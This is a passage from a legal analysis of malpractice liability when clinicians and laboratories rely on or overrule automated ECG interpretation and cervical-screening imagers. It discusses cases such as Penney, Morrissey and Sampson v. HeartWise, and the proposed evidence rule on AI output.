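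An emergency physician who advised the Commissioner found more on the tracing than either the machine or the registrar had reported: ST depression in three leads and possible abnormalities in two others. He thought the man had needed further assessment, but accepted that the interpretation was reasonable for someone with the registrar's experience. The Commissioner found no breach of the code.

As well as using the printout, the registrar had read the tracing, looked up the old one, checked the blood tests and discussed the patient with a consultant. The decision therefore supports a physician who reads the tracing carefully and reaches the same wrong answer as the machine, but not one who signs without reading it.

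A doctor who lacks the skill to read an ECG is not justified in relying on the machine either. A general practitioner who advised the Commissioner about the same patient's earlier care admitted that he did not consider himself competent to read ECGs, but he thought a doctor in that position should ask a cardiologist to look at the tracing rather than rely on the printout.

A careless signature may also have made no difference to the outcome. Suppose a cardiologist signs a wrong "normal" without looking at it, and only 40 in 100 careful cardiologists would have spotted the abnormality. The family can prove that he was careless, but will find it hard to prove that a careful look would probably have saved the patient, though a court that compensates lost chances might still award something. If 95 in 100 would have spotted it, the family can prove both carelessness and causation. A physician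 who signs without looking therefore runs the greatest risk of liability when the machine's mistake is obvious.

Both sides can use a wrong printout as evidence. The defense can argue that if the program missed the abnormality, it must have been hard to see, but this isn't very convincing, since a program can miss things that an experienced reader sees immediately. The patient's lawyer can argue that the physician copied the machine. This argument is strong if the final report repeats the machine's wording and the hospital's log shows that the physician had the tracing open for only three seconds.

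### The machine is right and the physician overrules it

When a physician overrules a correct computer reading, the patient must still prove that the physician's own reading was unreasonable. Even a careful physician can misread a difficult tracing that the computer gets right. But the physician can no longer say that nothing drew his attention to the problem. *Diggs* began with this kind of disagreement between physician and computer, although the appeal concerned only the cardiologist's duty.

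The largest reported settlement involved a 34-year-old man with no history of heart disease. According to Pilcher (2018) in *Medical Malpractice Insights*, a newsletter for emergency physicians, he arrived with cold sweats and crushing chest pain that spread down his left arm. The computer reported ischemic changes, signs that the heart muscle is getting too little blood, but the emergency physician called the ECG normal. An internist admitted the man and discharged him two days later with a diagnosis of anxiety and stress, without a stress test, an angiogram or a cardiologist's opinion.

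The patient then saw a cardiologist three times in three months and complained of chest pain each time. The cardiologist never looked at the hospital record or the original ECG. The man had a massive heart attack that badly damaged his heart and left his kidneys failing. He needed a heart transplant, but his kidney failure made him ineligible. The case settled before trial for $6 million.

The emergency physician insisted that the ECG was normal and said, "I always disregard the computer reading", explaining that he had more experience than the computer. He may well have been the better reader overall, but even a better reader can learn from a less accurate computer that makes different mistakes. When the computer unexpectedly reports "ischemia" in a man with crushing chest pain, the physician has good reason to look at the ECG again.

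Oginski Law, a New York firm that represented the patient, appears to describe the same case, so this is probably a single $6 million settlement. According to the firm, the hospital paid because it employed the emergency physician. He agreed under oath that misreading the ECG would violate accepted standards, but denied misreading it. The case then depended almost entirely on whether the tracing was abnormal. Three cardiologists told the firm that it was, and Pilcher reports that the defense's own expert agreed.

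The sum is a poor measure of the printout's value as evidence, because damages for a 34-year-old who can barely walk and cannot work would be very large in any case, and the suit named others besides the emergency physician. The internist blamed the cardiologist for doing nothing, but a later doctor's carelessness does not usually excuse an earlier doctor's, especially if the patient was sent home because of the first mistake.

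In Virginia, a man over 50 recovered $1.7 million after a doctor at an urgent care center overruled a computer's reading of his ECGs. His own lawyers describe the case in MichieHamlett's *Computer Interpreted Diagnostics Contradicts Doctors Diagnosis*. He smoked, had a family history of heart problems, and had chest pain that spread to his arms, back and mouth. The computer analysis indicated the early stages of a heart attack. A worried staff member showed the ECGs to the doctor, who judged them a harmless variation of normal. The defense's experts later conceded that the computer's reading was correct.

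The firm acknowledges that this concession did not prove malpractice by itself. It mainly criticizes the doctor for never ordering a troponin test. That seems the stronger argument, because it doesn't require a jury to interpret a subtle tracing. When a doctor disagrees with the machine about a patient with typical symptoms and several risk factors, a blood test can often settle the matter, and not ordering one is hard to explain.

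New Zealand's Health and Disability Commissioner has decided such a case. In December 2001 a 36-year-old man came to a medical center with a tight chest and shortness of breath. The ECG printout listed a possible infarct (an area of dead heart muscle), "possible anterior ischaemia" and "abnormal ECG". The general practitioner remembered reading only the line about a possibly enlarged left atrium. He diagnosed a chest infection and sent the man home with antibiotics. The man collapsed that afternoon and died.

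The doctor later said that he could see obvious abnormalities as soon as a copy of the ECG came off the fax machine. He had suffered a concussion two days before the consultation, and his lawyer asked the Commissioner to judge him against a competent doctor with an unknown disability. The Commissioner refused, judged him against a responsible doctor without a concussion, and found a major departure from professional standards.

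The Commissioner's adviser, another general practitioner, noted that such machines over-interpret and that the reader has to judge whether an abnormality matters. He read the tracing himself and agreed with the machine. He also said that the patient would probably have died even in the hospital because his arteries were so badly blocked. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the family would probably have lost a negligence suit on causation.

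In all these cases, other physicians eventually agreed with the machine's reading, so the cases are poor evidence of how often overruling a printout is dangerous. They come from law firms, which advertise their successes, and from a newsletter about lawsuits. Physicians often overrule machines, as they did at Cedars-Sinai, and when they are right there is usually nothing to sue about.

### The machine is wrong and the physician overrules it

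Physicians who correctly dismiss a false alarm can still face a complaint if the patient later has a heart attack. The family will find the words "abnormal ECG" in the chart and may reasonably think the reading was correct. They would have to prove that it was correct and that a competent physician would have accepted it.

Two experts later disagreed about whether the machine had correctly read the 43-year-old New Zealand man's ECG at his first emergency visit, on March 25, 2000. It had printed "ABNORMAL ECG", but an emergency specialist found nothing abnormal on examination and sent him home. A cardiologist told the Health and Disability Commissioner that the tracing was within the normal range. The Commissioner's emergency adviser thought it showed subtle signs compatible with heart disease.

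The adviser said a doctor must either accept the machine's findings or reject them and explain why. The cardiologist replied that many experienced clinicians, including him, do not routinely read the printed comments because they are so often wrong. The emergency physician in the $6 million case had a similar attitude. The important difference is that a cardiologist was willing to defend this tracing as normal, while even the defense's expert in the American case would not.

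The Commissioner found no breach, reasoning that the specialist had interpreted the ECG with reasonable care "if he did see" it. That was generous, because the specialist could not remember whether he had looked at the ECG that night, and his notes did not mention it. If he never looked, he did not interpret it. An American jury that heard the same two experts could have gone either way. In England, *Bolam* would give a doctor in his position considerable protection if he had read the ECG.

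The Commissioner was stricter about an ECG from October 1999, when the same man saw his general practitioner. The machine labelled it "borderline", and the receptionist filed it before the doctor had seen it. The cardiologist considered this tracing normal too, while the emergency adviser thought it might show heart disease. The Commissioner did not need to decide which of them was right, because the doctor was responsible for reading the result of a test he had ordered, and his failure to do so breached the code.

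In a negligence suit, the family would have had to show that reading the ECG would have changed the man's treatment. The doctor said he would have consulted a cardiologist, but the cardiologist he eventually asked found the tracing reassuring, so the family would probably have lost. New Zealand's code does not require that proof. The Otago Daily Times' *Doctor at fault after woman died days after Covid vaccine* reports a more recent case in which a deputy commissioner faulted a doctor for not properly following up an abnormal ECG but did not find that the patient's death was preventable.

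### How the printout becomes evidence

A printout can help either side only if the judge lets the jury see it. The usual objection is that it is hearsay, an out-of-court statement offered to prove what it asserts. State courts hear most American malpractice cases, and many have rules similar to the Federal Rules of Evidence, which federal courts apply.

The objection fails if the patient uses the printout only to show that the physician had a warning. "Possible anterior ischaemia" was a warning whether or not it was correct, and the jury can consider how a careful physician would have responded.

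If the patient offers the same words to prove that the heart really was short of blood, the hearsay objection is more serious but will probably still fail. The federal hearsay rule covers statements by people, not machines. Furman (2026), a federal judge, chairs the committee that drafts changes to the federal evidence rules. He adds in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that the hearsay rule is "likely to be inapplicable" to AI output because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine a program. The confirming physician's signed interpretation is a person's statement, but it can normally be admitted under an exception for records that an organization routinely keeps, which extends to diagnoses.

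The party offering the printout must also show that it is authentic. A witness can describe the system and show that it produces accurate results, or a qualified person can certify the record under Rule 902(13). As Furman's committee notes, such a certificate does not establish that the machine's diagnosis is reliable.

The reliability of a machine reading normally becomes an issue through expert testimony. A cardiologist who relies on the reading in her testimony must satisfy Rule 702, which requires sufficient facts and reliable methods, reliably applied to the case. Rule 703 lets her rely on inadmissible material if experts in her field reasonably rely on that kind of material. The other side could object that many cardiologists do not trust the printed comments. She can avoid most of this argument by reading the tracing herself and explaining to the jury what she sees.

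Rule 702 does not clearly apply if a party introduces the machine's conclusion without an expert, for example through the technician who ran the test. Proposed Rule 707 would require the output in that case to meet the same standards as an expert's testimony. *Decoding Proposed Rule 707* (National Law Review, 2025) quotes a version that covered all "machine-generated evidence". The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group, objected that this wording, taken literally, would include any computer printout.

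The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) heard testimony at two hearings and received more than 70 written comments on its proposed rule. According to Furman, most commentators thought "machine-generated" was too broad, and the committee redrafted the rule to cover "artificial intelligence" instead. The new draft would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its result, but in exceptional circumstances a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The party offering the evidence would also have to give the other side reasonable notice.

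Rule 707 is not in force. In May 2026 the committee decided not to publish the new draft for comment, and planned to have technology experts examine it at its fall meeting. In June the committee above it sent the proposal back for more study, according to a timeline by the law firm Proskauer. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version of the rule was more than three years from taking effect.

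The redraft might still cover an ordinary ECG program. It defines AI as a machine-based system that can make "predictions, recommendations or decisions" for objectives that people have set, and a program that prints "possible anterior ischaemia" arguably does this even if people wrote all its rules. But the effect on malpractice cases would probably be small, because the proposed rule applies only to AI evidence offered without an expert, and the patient nearly always needs an expert to explain the tracing anyway.

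Judges could now use two suggestions from the committee's draft note. One is to ask whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar to the case. For an ECG this should mean the same version of the program and the same kind of finding. The other is to tell jurors that machines make mistakes and not to assume a result is reliable just because a machine produced it.

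## Who answers for an abnormality missed in machine-assisted cervical screening?

A cardiologist who confirms an ECG can see the whole tracing, but a pathologist may sign a cervical report without looking at the slide, and a screener who uses an imager may look at only part of it. The leading court decisions on missed cervical abnormalities, from South Dakota, England and Ireland, concern the people who read slides and the organizations behind them. None of these courts decided who is liable when an imager misses abnormal cells, so that question has to be argued from what they held about people.

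### A pathologist's signature on every report

The lawsuit that Gatter retells under changed names is *Sander v. Geib, Elston, Frost Professional Ass'n*, decided by the South Dakota Supreme Court in 1993. Kimberlee Sander had seven Pap tests between 1977 and 1987. The same laboratory read them all and reported the first six as negative. It screened slides manually, and pathologists signed reports on slides they had not seen. Sander died of cervical cancer in September 1988, at age 34, and a jury awarded $3.7 million.

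James Rud was the pathologist most exposed to a claim of misreading a slide. In 1986 the screener noted moderate inflammation on Sander's slide, and Rud made a habit of checking inflamed slides himself. He judged the extent of the inflammation but did not look for abnormal cells. Gatter thinks Rud should have reviewed the whole slide once he had it. A colleague who signed the report without examining the slide would have had a better defense, even though Rud did more than the laboratory's routine required.

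Vicarious liability for the screener's mistake avoids this problem, but a pathologist who supervises a screener is not her employer if both work for the laboratory. *Sander* did not test how far a pathologist is liable for a screener's mistakes, because the trial judge dismissed one individual defendant and the parties agreed that only the laboratory would pay any judgment against the others.

That agreement affected the size of the award. The trial judge applied South Dakota's cap on malpractice damages and cut the award from $3.7 million to $1 million. The state's Supreme Court restored the full amount because the laboratory was a professional association, a kind of company the cap did not cover.

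Patients can also sue the screener personally. A widower sued a cytotechnologist and other defendants over the reading of his wife's Pap slides or the supervision of that reading, in an American case that went to appeal (opinion by Justice Schmidt).

Sander's family also accused the laboratory of choosing and supervising its staff badly, and this claim affected which evidence the jury heard. According to Gatter, a coworker had told a supervisor that the screener who read the 1984 and 1986 slides was sloppy and hurried. The laboratory objected that the complaint proved nothing about those two slides. The trial judge admitted it as evidence of poor supervision, and the Supreme Court found no abuse of discretion, although it acknowledged that the evidence hurt the laboratory. The judge also admitted the 1987 slide. Misreading that slide had arguably caused no delay, but it could help the jury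 decide whether the laboratory's readers were skilled enough and whether they had a pattern of mistakes.

The laboratory argued that the deadline for suing over the 1984 slide had passed. The Supreme Court allowed the claim because it treated the years of routine tests as one continuing relationship, on which Sander's doctor had relied. Gatter worries that this exposes laboratories to more claims over Pap tests than over a single breast biopsy, since most women have many Pap tests over many years.

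With all three slides in evidence, the trial was as much about the laboratory's general competence as about one mistake. Gatter cites the pathologist Richard DeMay, who wanted Pap litigation to focus on "the track record, not the individual case". This makes sense because even excellent screeners miss some abnormalities. But three slides from one woman who developed cancer are a poor measure of a track record. A jury would learn more by comparing the screener's miss rate over thousands of slides with other screeners' rates.

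### *Penney* and the three questions

English judges have had to decide how sure a screener must be before calling a slide negative. The England and Wales Court of Appeal's *Penney & Ors v East Kent Health Authority* (1999) concerned three women and four smears, taken between 1989 and 1992, that screeners had reported as negative. All three women developed adenocarcinoma of the cervix, which is harder to detect on a smear than the more common squamous type, and had surgery that included a hysterectomy. They won at trial, and the health authority appealed. *Health authority loses cervical smear appeal* (Dyer, 1999) reports that the Department of Health supported the appeal because it feared that the ruling would require unattainable accuracy and threaten the national screening program.

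The Court of Appeal divided the problem into three questions:

1. What was on the slide?
2. Could a screener using reasonable care have failed to see it?
3. Could a reasonably competent screener who saw it have treated the slide as negative?

The first question is purely factual. If the experts disagree about which cells are on the slide, the judge has to decide who is right, and the *Bolam* test does not help the defendant. *Bolam* applies to the other two questions, which concern competence, but *Bolitho* still requires the defense experts' opinion to have a logical basis.

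By the time of the trial, experts on both sides agreed that Sandra Penney's slide showed four or five inflamed groups of cells with visible changes and was not normal. The authority's experts said that a screener in 1993 could not have been expected to tell whether the changes were precancerous or a harmless reaction. The trial judge accepted this and held that the screener should have passed the slide on for exactly that reason, because his "function was to observe and to record", not to diagnose.

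So the difficulty of the slide counted against the screener. The New Zealand registrar who misread a subtle ECG was excused because a careful doctor with his experience could have read it the same way. But a screener who sees cells she can't interpret can easily refer the slide to a checker, so difficulty excuses her only if it made the cells hard to see. In an agreed background report, the experts accepted that competent screeners will inevitably miss some subtle abnormalities and small numbers of abnormal cells.

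The phrase "absolute confidence" came into the case through the authority's own expert, Elizabeth Hudson, who trained screeners. The judge asked her whether a screener should pass on any slide that she was not absolutely confident was normal, and Hudson said yes. The authority's other experts took the same approach. Hudson still declined to criticize the screener who read Penney's slide, because screeners have to exercise judgment. The judge did not think she could hold both positions about that slide.

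The authority also argued that if screeners referred every doubtful slide, they would overload the system and distress women unnecessarily. The Court of Appeal considered some anxiety and a repeat smear minor compared with a missed cancer. This is surely right for an individual patient, but for a screening program it depends on how many healthy women are called back for each cancer prevented, which the court did not try to calculate.

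The court's treatment of Helen Palmer's second slide is less convincing. One expert thought urgent referral was "absolutely mandatory", while two others would have called the slide negative. The court took this disagreement as further evidence that no screener could treat the changes as harmless. But the screener in 1990 could not have known that pathologists would later disagree, and taken literally, the argument would make any dispute between experts evidence against the screener. The court also allowed the trial judge to treat Palmer's later cancer as consistent with her experts' reading of the slide, which is hard to separate from hindsight.

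One of the women's experts had tried a more direct test by having screeners at his own laboratory examine the slides. The exercise had several flaws, and the judge gave it little weight.

The Court of Appeal dismissed the appeal but limited its ruling to the four slides, all of which the trial judge had found to contain obvious abnormalities. It stressed that a patient can't prove negligence just by showing that she developed cancer after a negative result. National standards published in 1996 allowed for screeners to miss 5 to 15% of abnormal smears, and the judges saw no conflict between that figure and their decision. The parties had left causation to be decided later, so the case does not establish whether correct reports would have spared the women surgery.

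### Ruth Morrissey's two slides

Twenty years later the Irish courts adopted *Penney* in a case about CervicalCheck, the national screening program run by Ireland's public health service, the Health Service Executive (HSE). The HSE hired private laboratories to read the slides. Timoney (2019), in *CervicalCheck*, describes what happened to Ruth Morrissey. In August 2009 Quest Diagnostics in the United States reported her sample as adequate and negative. In August 2012 Medlab in Ireland also reported an adequate sample, with no evidence of abnormal growth. She went to her doctor with bleeding in 2014, and tests found cervical cancer.

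Each laboratory then reviewed its own slide and decided that the original result had been wrong. Medlab's reviewer noted that the 2012 sample was "scanty". CervicalCheck had both review results by 2015, but Morrissey did not learn of them until 2018. By the time her case reached the High Court, she was terminally ill.

In May 2019, Judge Kevin Cross applied the *Penney* questions and found both laboratories negligent. Quest had been negligent in reading the 2009 slide. The 2012 slide also contained abnormal cells, but Cross held that Medlab's screener had not been negligent in failing to record them, because of the nature of the cells. Medlab had, however, been negligent in not checking whether the sample was adequate. If it had checked, it would probably have reported the sample as inadequate, and Morrissey would have had another test within one to three months.

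The laboratories also denied causation. They argued that her cancer had probably not been developing in 2009 or 2012, or that further tests would not have found it. Cross rejected this and held all three defendants liable for €2,152,508:

| Part of the award | Amount |
|---|---|
| Ruth Morrissey, general damages | €500,000 |
| Ruth Morrissey, financial losses | €247,508 |
| Paul Morrissey (her husband), general damages | €60,000 |
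| Paul Morrissey, financial losses | €1,345,000 |

The last item included her lost future income and the cost of caring for their daughter. On appeal, the Supreme Court of Ireland cut it by €575,000 in *Morrissey v Health Service Executive* (2020). That sum was for services she would have provided to the family if she had lived, which under Irish law only dependants can claim, in a separate kind of action. The reduction brought the total to €1,577,508 but did not affect the family, because the government had promised to pay the full original award regardless. Ruth Morrissey died in July 2020, a few days before the court made the reduction.

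The HSE admitted that it breached its duty by not telling her about the reviews. She argued that if she had known, she would have insisted on scans in 2016 or 2017 that might have caught the cancer's return, but the HSE had to pay only a further €10,000 in nominal damages.

Gatter's 2003 advice to American laboratories about such reviews is quite different. Federal rules required a laboratory that found moderate dysplasia or worse to re-examine the patient's available negative slides from the previous five years. The laboratory had to issue an amended report only if the new diagnosis would change her care. Gatter recommends documenting that the review took place but not the reviewer's findings, because a diagnosis made in hindsight strengthens the patient's legal case and does nothing for her health. That is reasonable advice for winning lawsuits, but it is harder to defend to a patient who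 learns years later that a laboratory had already concluded her results were wrong.

### Does "absolute confidence" make every miss negligent?

Cross had said that a screener should not classify a slide as negative unless she had "absolute confidence" that it was. *In pursuit of absolute confidence* (Reilly, 2020) reports that many Irish doctors feared the judge had created a new legal standard under which any error would be negligent. Louise O'Reilly, a member of the Irish parliament, asked the health minister what the ruling meant for CervicalCheck, given that every screening test has an intrinsic error rate (Oireachtas, *Dáil Éireann Debate*, 2019). At the Supreme Court, Quest's barrister said the "absolute confidence" test would lead to more false positives and more rescreening (The Irish Times, *People screening for cancer should not be ‘frightened of the courts’*).

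Morrissey's solicitor, Cian O'Carroll, disagreed. He said in The Irish Times' *Gynaecological oncologist expresses concern over cervical cancer ruling* that the judgment only adopted what had been UK law since 1999, and that critics were turning it into a "bogeyman".

The worry was understandable, though. If a screener may pass a slide only when she is sure it is normal, and the slide turns out to contain abnormal cells, one could easily conclude that she should not have been sure. Some of Cross's own language suggested the same. He said that reporting a slide as normal when there was any room for doubt would breach the legal standard, and in one sense there is always room for doubt about a slide with abnormal cells on it.

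The Supreme Court upheld him in March 2020, in a judgment by Chief Justice Frank Clarke with which the other four judges agreed. Clarke held that the legal test is still the one in *Dunne v National Maternity Hospital* (1989), which Hayes Solicitors' *‘Dunne’ principles remain the appropriate legal test for medical negligence in Ireland* sets out in full. A practitioner is negligent if no practitioner of equal status and skill, acting with ordinary care, would have failed in the same way. Following a general and approved practice is a defense, unless the practice has inherent defects that ought to be obvious to anyone who considers it properly.

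"Absolute confidence" describes what Clarke called the "standard of approach", meaning how a competent screener goes about the job. The Irish Times' *Court rejects fears it has created new health screening standard* reports that he denied the courts had invented this standard, which came from the witnesses. Some of the laboratories' experts quibbled over the word "absolute", but Irish Legal News' *HSE and labs' appeal dismissed in Ruth Morrissey cervical smear case* quotes Clarke's finding that all of them agreed a screener must not give a clear result if she has any doubt about what she sees. According to RTÉ, he also conceded that the phrase may have caused more confusion than clarity.

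It helps to imagine giving a disputed slide to 100 competent screeners on an ordinary working day, without telling them that the patient later developed cancer. If practically all of them would hesitate over it, a screener who reported it as negative was negligent, even if she thought it was probably normal, because a negative report requires confidence. If 30 of them would pass it without doubt, passing it was a mistake that careful screeners make, and she was not negligent under *Dunne*. The need for confidence does not make screeners liable for every abnormality that they honestly and competently failed to recognize.

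Clarke's best evidence for this reading was Medlab's 2012 slide. Cross applied the "absolute confidence" test to it and found that it contained abnormal cells, but still held that the screener's failure to identify them was not negligent. Clarke therefore called the claim that every error must be negligent "demonstrably wrong", and said that anyone who had read the High Court judgment would have seen this. He was logically right, but Medlab still lost, and a laboratory manager who looked only at the result might understandably not have felt reassured.

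Clarke answered the practical objection by pointing out that British screeners already worked to this standard and their programs had not become unworkable. This is good evidence against what he called the "doomsday" predictions. It is weaker evidence against the more modest claim that fear of lawsuits will lead screeners to call more slides borderline, since a program can make many unnecessary referrals and still function. Clarke also noted that in Britain, reviewers who re-examine the earlier slides of women with cancer disagree with the original screener in a significant proportion of cases. Treating every such disagreement as negligence would make one of the world's most respected screening programs negligent on a large scale, which seems a good reason not to do so.

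The standard comes from the profession, so it can change as professional practice changes. A court in 2026 would have to ask how competent screeners work now, including how they use imagers, and could not rely only on what experts said about manual screening in the 1990s.

### Why the HSE was liable for laboratories it did not run

Cross had held the HSE responsible for the laboratories' mistakes on two grounds, but the Supreme Court accepted only one. The screeners worked for separate companies under contract to the HSE, and Clarke ruled that the HSE was not vicariously liable for their negligence. English and Canadian judges have extended vicarious liability partly to ensure that someone with money compensates the victim. Clarke called that aim "laudable" but doubted that it helped a court decide the doctrine's limits.

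He instead held the HSE liable for breach of a non-delegable duty. According to the Supreme Court of Ireland's summary of the ruling, the HSE had taken on responsibility for the screening scheme even though others did the screening. It therefore had to answer to the patients if the laboratories did the work negligently.

In a case like this, vicarious liability and a non-delegable duty lead to much the same result for the patient, but she has to prove different things. Vicarious liability would have required her to show that the laboratories were something like the HSE's employees. Under a non-delegable duty, she has to show that the HSE took responsibility for her screening and that the laboratory was negligent, but not that the HSE controlled an American company's screeners or chose the company carelessly.

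The HSE may not ultimately bear the cost. The Irish Times reported that the laboratories had indemnified it for everything except the €10,000, so the duty mainly determines whom a patient can sue. That still helps a woman who would otherwise have to sue a foreign company or one that has gone out of business.

The duty has limits. Clarke described it as a developing area of law that applies in exceptional circumstances. McKeever, Crowley and colleagues (2021), lawyers writing about the case's aftermath, say that the duty's extent has become harder to define and that decisions depend heavily on their facts. In *Mitchell v HSE*, the parents of a woman who had taken part in CervicalCheck and later died sued for nervous shock, and the High Court held that screening services owe no duty of care to patients' relatives (William Fry, *High Court Confirms Scope of Duty of Care*, 2023).

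### When the imager chose where to look

*Sander* and *Penney* involved manual screening. *Morrissey* may have involved a machine, but the courts' findings do not appear to have depended on one. Timoney says that the laboratories used the "Thin Prep Image System" to make a slide from every sample, and that a screener then examined the slide. ThinPrep is the brand name of both a device that makes slides from liquid samples and an imager that selects fields on those slides. Her description fits the slide-making device better, and neither she nor the Supreme Court, in its summary, mentions selected fields.

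Suppose a woman's slide has a small cluster of precancerous cells near one edge. A ThinPrep imager selects 22 fields, none of which includes the cluster. The screener examines all 22, finds nothing unusual and reports the slide as negative, which the approved procedure allows. Years later the woman has cancer, and her expert witness finds the cluster in five minutes.

The first *Penney* question favours the patient, because the cluster is on the slide. The second almost certainly does not, because a careful screener could easily have failed to see cells that the imager never showed her. If the screener was not negligent, her employer is not vicariously liable. A non-delegable duty like the HSE's would not help the patient either, because it makes the defendant answer for negligent work, and so far nobody has been negligent.

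The woman's expert would therefore closely examine the 22 fields. If one of them contained a few cells that a competent screener would have doubted, the screener was careless not to examine the whole slide, and a full examination would probably have found the cluster. Even a single doubtful cell in a selected field could decide the case, although the cluster was elsewhere on the slide. To defend itself properly, the laboratory would need a record of which fields the imager had selected.

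The woman might argue that nobody can have absolute confidence in a slide after looking at only part of it. Cross's version of the test gives her some support, since he wanted screeners to be confident that the sample contained no abnormalities. But in Clarke's account, the standard the witnesses agreed on concerned doubt about "what is seen on a slide". An Irish court that followed Clarke's approach would ask experts what competent screeners do when they work with an imager. If they routinely rely on the selected fields, the screener has followed a general and approved practice, and the woman would have to show that the practice was obviously defective. That would be difficult when the FDA has approved the device and many laboratories use it, especially since manual screeners miss abnormalities too.

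Rud's half-examination of the 1986 slide in *Sander* is easier to criticize. Like the screener in this example, he examined a slide for a limited purpose and missed what he was not looking for. But he had the whole slide in front of him and set the limit himself, while the screener was following a tested procedure for finding abnormal cells.

Medlab's other failure would apply more easily to machine-assisted screening. A laboratory has to make sure that a sample contains enough cells to be worth reading, and 22 fields on a sparse slide may look clean only because they contain few cells. If a laboratory skipped that check, the patient could rely on the 2012 finding in *Morrissey* without having to prove that anyone overlooked an abnormal cell.

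A patient's lawyer could also easily adapt the claim of poor supervision in *Sander* to machines. Instead of a coworker's complaint about a hurried screener, the lawyer would ask for the imager's maintenance records, the laboratory's tests of the device before it went into use, and any later evidence that it was missing abnormalities. A laboratory that noticed an unusual number of misses and kept using the imager in the same way would be in roughly the same position as one that ignored the coworker. The routine re-examination of 10% of negative cases would be a poor defense if the second screener looked only at the same fields, because the screener could not see what the imager had left out.

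### Slides that no person examined

Some laboratories have gone further and reported slides as negative without anyone examining them. AutoPap, a slide scanner that the FDA approved for primary screening in 1998, could classify up to a quarter of a laboratory's slides as needing "no further review". At a laboratory the size of the one in *Sander*, which processed about 18,000 slides a year, up to 4,500 women a year could receive results from the machine alone.

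A woman whose cancer AutoPap missed could not blame a screener, because no person looked at her slide. The second and third *Penney* questions concern what a careful person would have seen and done, so she would have to challenge the decision to release the slide unread. She would have a strong case if the laboratory ran types of slides that the approval did not cover, or neglected the checks that the manufacturer required. If it followed the instructions, she would have to argue that no competent laboratory would have released any slides unread. An American laboratory could reply that the FDA had approved exactly this use, which would not be conclusive but would impress most juries. Her lawyer might answer that the laboratory could have had the slide rechecked using another device, such as Papnet, which picked out suspicious cells for a person to examine on slides already read as negative.

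A pathologist's signature would be much harder to justify for a slide that AutoPap released than in *Sander*, where a trained screener had at least searched every slide. The signature would suggest that a physician had vouched for a reading that no human had made, and a treating clinician might rely on it when deciding whether a patient with bleeding needed more tests. A laboratory could reduce that danger, and probably its own liability, by stating on the report that no person had examined the slide.

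If nobody in the laboratory was negligent, the woman would have to seek compensation from the manufacturer, and pre-emption may block that claim.

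## Can the device maker or the hospital be made to share the liability?

A patient who can't prove that a physician or screener was careless may still want to sue the company that made the machine, or the hospital or clinic that used it. A physician sued alone also has reason to bring them into the case, since a jury might assign them part of the blame. American courts have decided few such claims. The most useful decision for both makers and physicians is *Sampson v. HeartWise*.

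### A normal report in Albertville

The Alabama Supreme Court set out the facts of *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al.* in a May 2023 opinion, available on Justia. Joshua Sampson's father had died at 56 of right ventricular dysplasia, a congenital heart defect, and the family wanted to know whether anyone had inherited it. On August 21, 2015, Sampson, who was 29, went to a screening clinic in Albertville, Alabama. Two family doctors, William Nixon and Jeffrey Saylor, owned the clinic through a company called Isaac Health and licensed its screening program from HeartWise, a company in Austin, Texas.

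The clinic's staff ran up to 31 tests, including an ECG and a limited ultrasound of the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber. The father's disease was on the right side of the heart. They sent the measurements to Austin, where HeartWise's employees entered them into software that labelled each result "normal" or "abnormal". No doctor at HeartWise looked at the results. Saylor believed that HeartWise never received the ultrasound images, only the numbers that the clinic's ultrasonographer had taken from them. He testified that nobody interpreted the images before Sampson died.

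The software labelled the ultrasound data normal. The report also listed the ECG as normal "as interpreted by medical provider", because Saylor had read the tracing himself. So the dispute about the ECG concerned a physician's own reading, and the widow's two experts disagreed about it. A family physician thought the tracing could be read as normal, while a cardiologist thought its quality was so poor that he would have asked for another.

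In September a nurse practitioner reviewed the report with Sampson and his mother and advised him to lose weight, exercise and stop using tobacco. According to his mother, he asked whether he was healthy and could get on with his life, and the nurse said yes. Sampson collapsed at home on October 5 and died that day. A private autopsy found that he had died of an abnormal heart rhythm caused by hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a thickening of the heart muscle.

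His widow, Alicia, sued HeartWise, Isaac Health and the two doctors for wrongful death. The trial judge dismissed the whole case, but the Alabama Supreme Court revived part of it.

| Claim | Result on appeal | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence against HeartWise | Stayed dismissed | Interpreting the tests was the doctors' job, and there was no evidence of a mistake in HeartWise's own work |
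| Fraud against HeartWise | Revived | A jury could find that Sampson relied on the company's website |
| Negligence against the doctors and Isaac Health | Revived | They had never asked the trial judge to dismiss it |
| Fraud against Isaac Health | Stayed dismissed | Sampson saw the clinic's signs only after arriving for his appointment |

The third result was procedural and did not decide whether doctors can be at fault for trusting software. The doctors had asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, only on fraud, but the judge dismissed the negligence claim as well. On appeal the doctors conceded that they had never requested this, and the Supreme Court sent the claim back for that reason alone. It did not consider whether the doctors should have questioned the word "normal", ordered a full echocardiogram or referred Sampson to a cardiologist. Two justices would have let the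 dismissal stand because Alicia Sampson had not first raised the error with the trial judge.

HeartWise won on negligence partly because its license agreement left the clinic with "final decision-making authority with respect to patient care". Alicia Sampson argued that a mistake in a report could foreseeably injure a patient. The court agreed, but said HeartWise would have been responsible only for entering the data incorrectly or using inaccurate protocols in its software. Her complaint alleged neither, and instead accused the company of misdiagnosing her husband, which was the doctors' work.

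Her own cardiologist weakened the claim further by testifying that the program suited people in their fifties and that Isaac Health should never have put a 29-year-old through it. He added that he was not criticizing HeartWise. On appeal, she tried to argue that HeartWise had designed the program negligently, but she had not alleged this in her complaint, and her experts had not said it either.

HLC cites the case as an example of how contract terms can protect a developer. They did so here, but the protection has an important gap. HeartWise's software compared numbers with set limits, whereas an ECG program interprets the tracing. A patient who claims that the program's diagnostic rules are wrong is therefore challenging the protocols, which even the Alabama court treated as the developer's responsibility. A better-prepared complaint against an ECG maker could get further than Alicia Sampson's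 did.

The fraud claim survived because of HeartWise's advertising. Its brochure said that its assessment "[e]liminates months of experimentation finding the right diagnosis" for conditions including heart disease, while in court the company insisted that the program was for screening, not diagnosis. HeartWise argued that any fraud claim had ended when Sampson died. The court replied that his widow was using the alleged fraud to prove wrongful death, so Alabama's rule on claims that end when the claimant dies did not apply.

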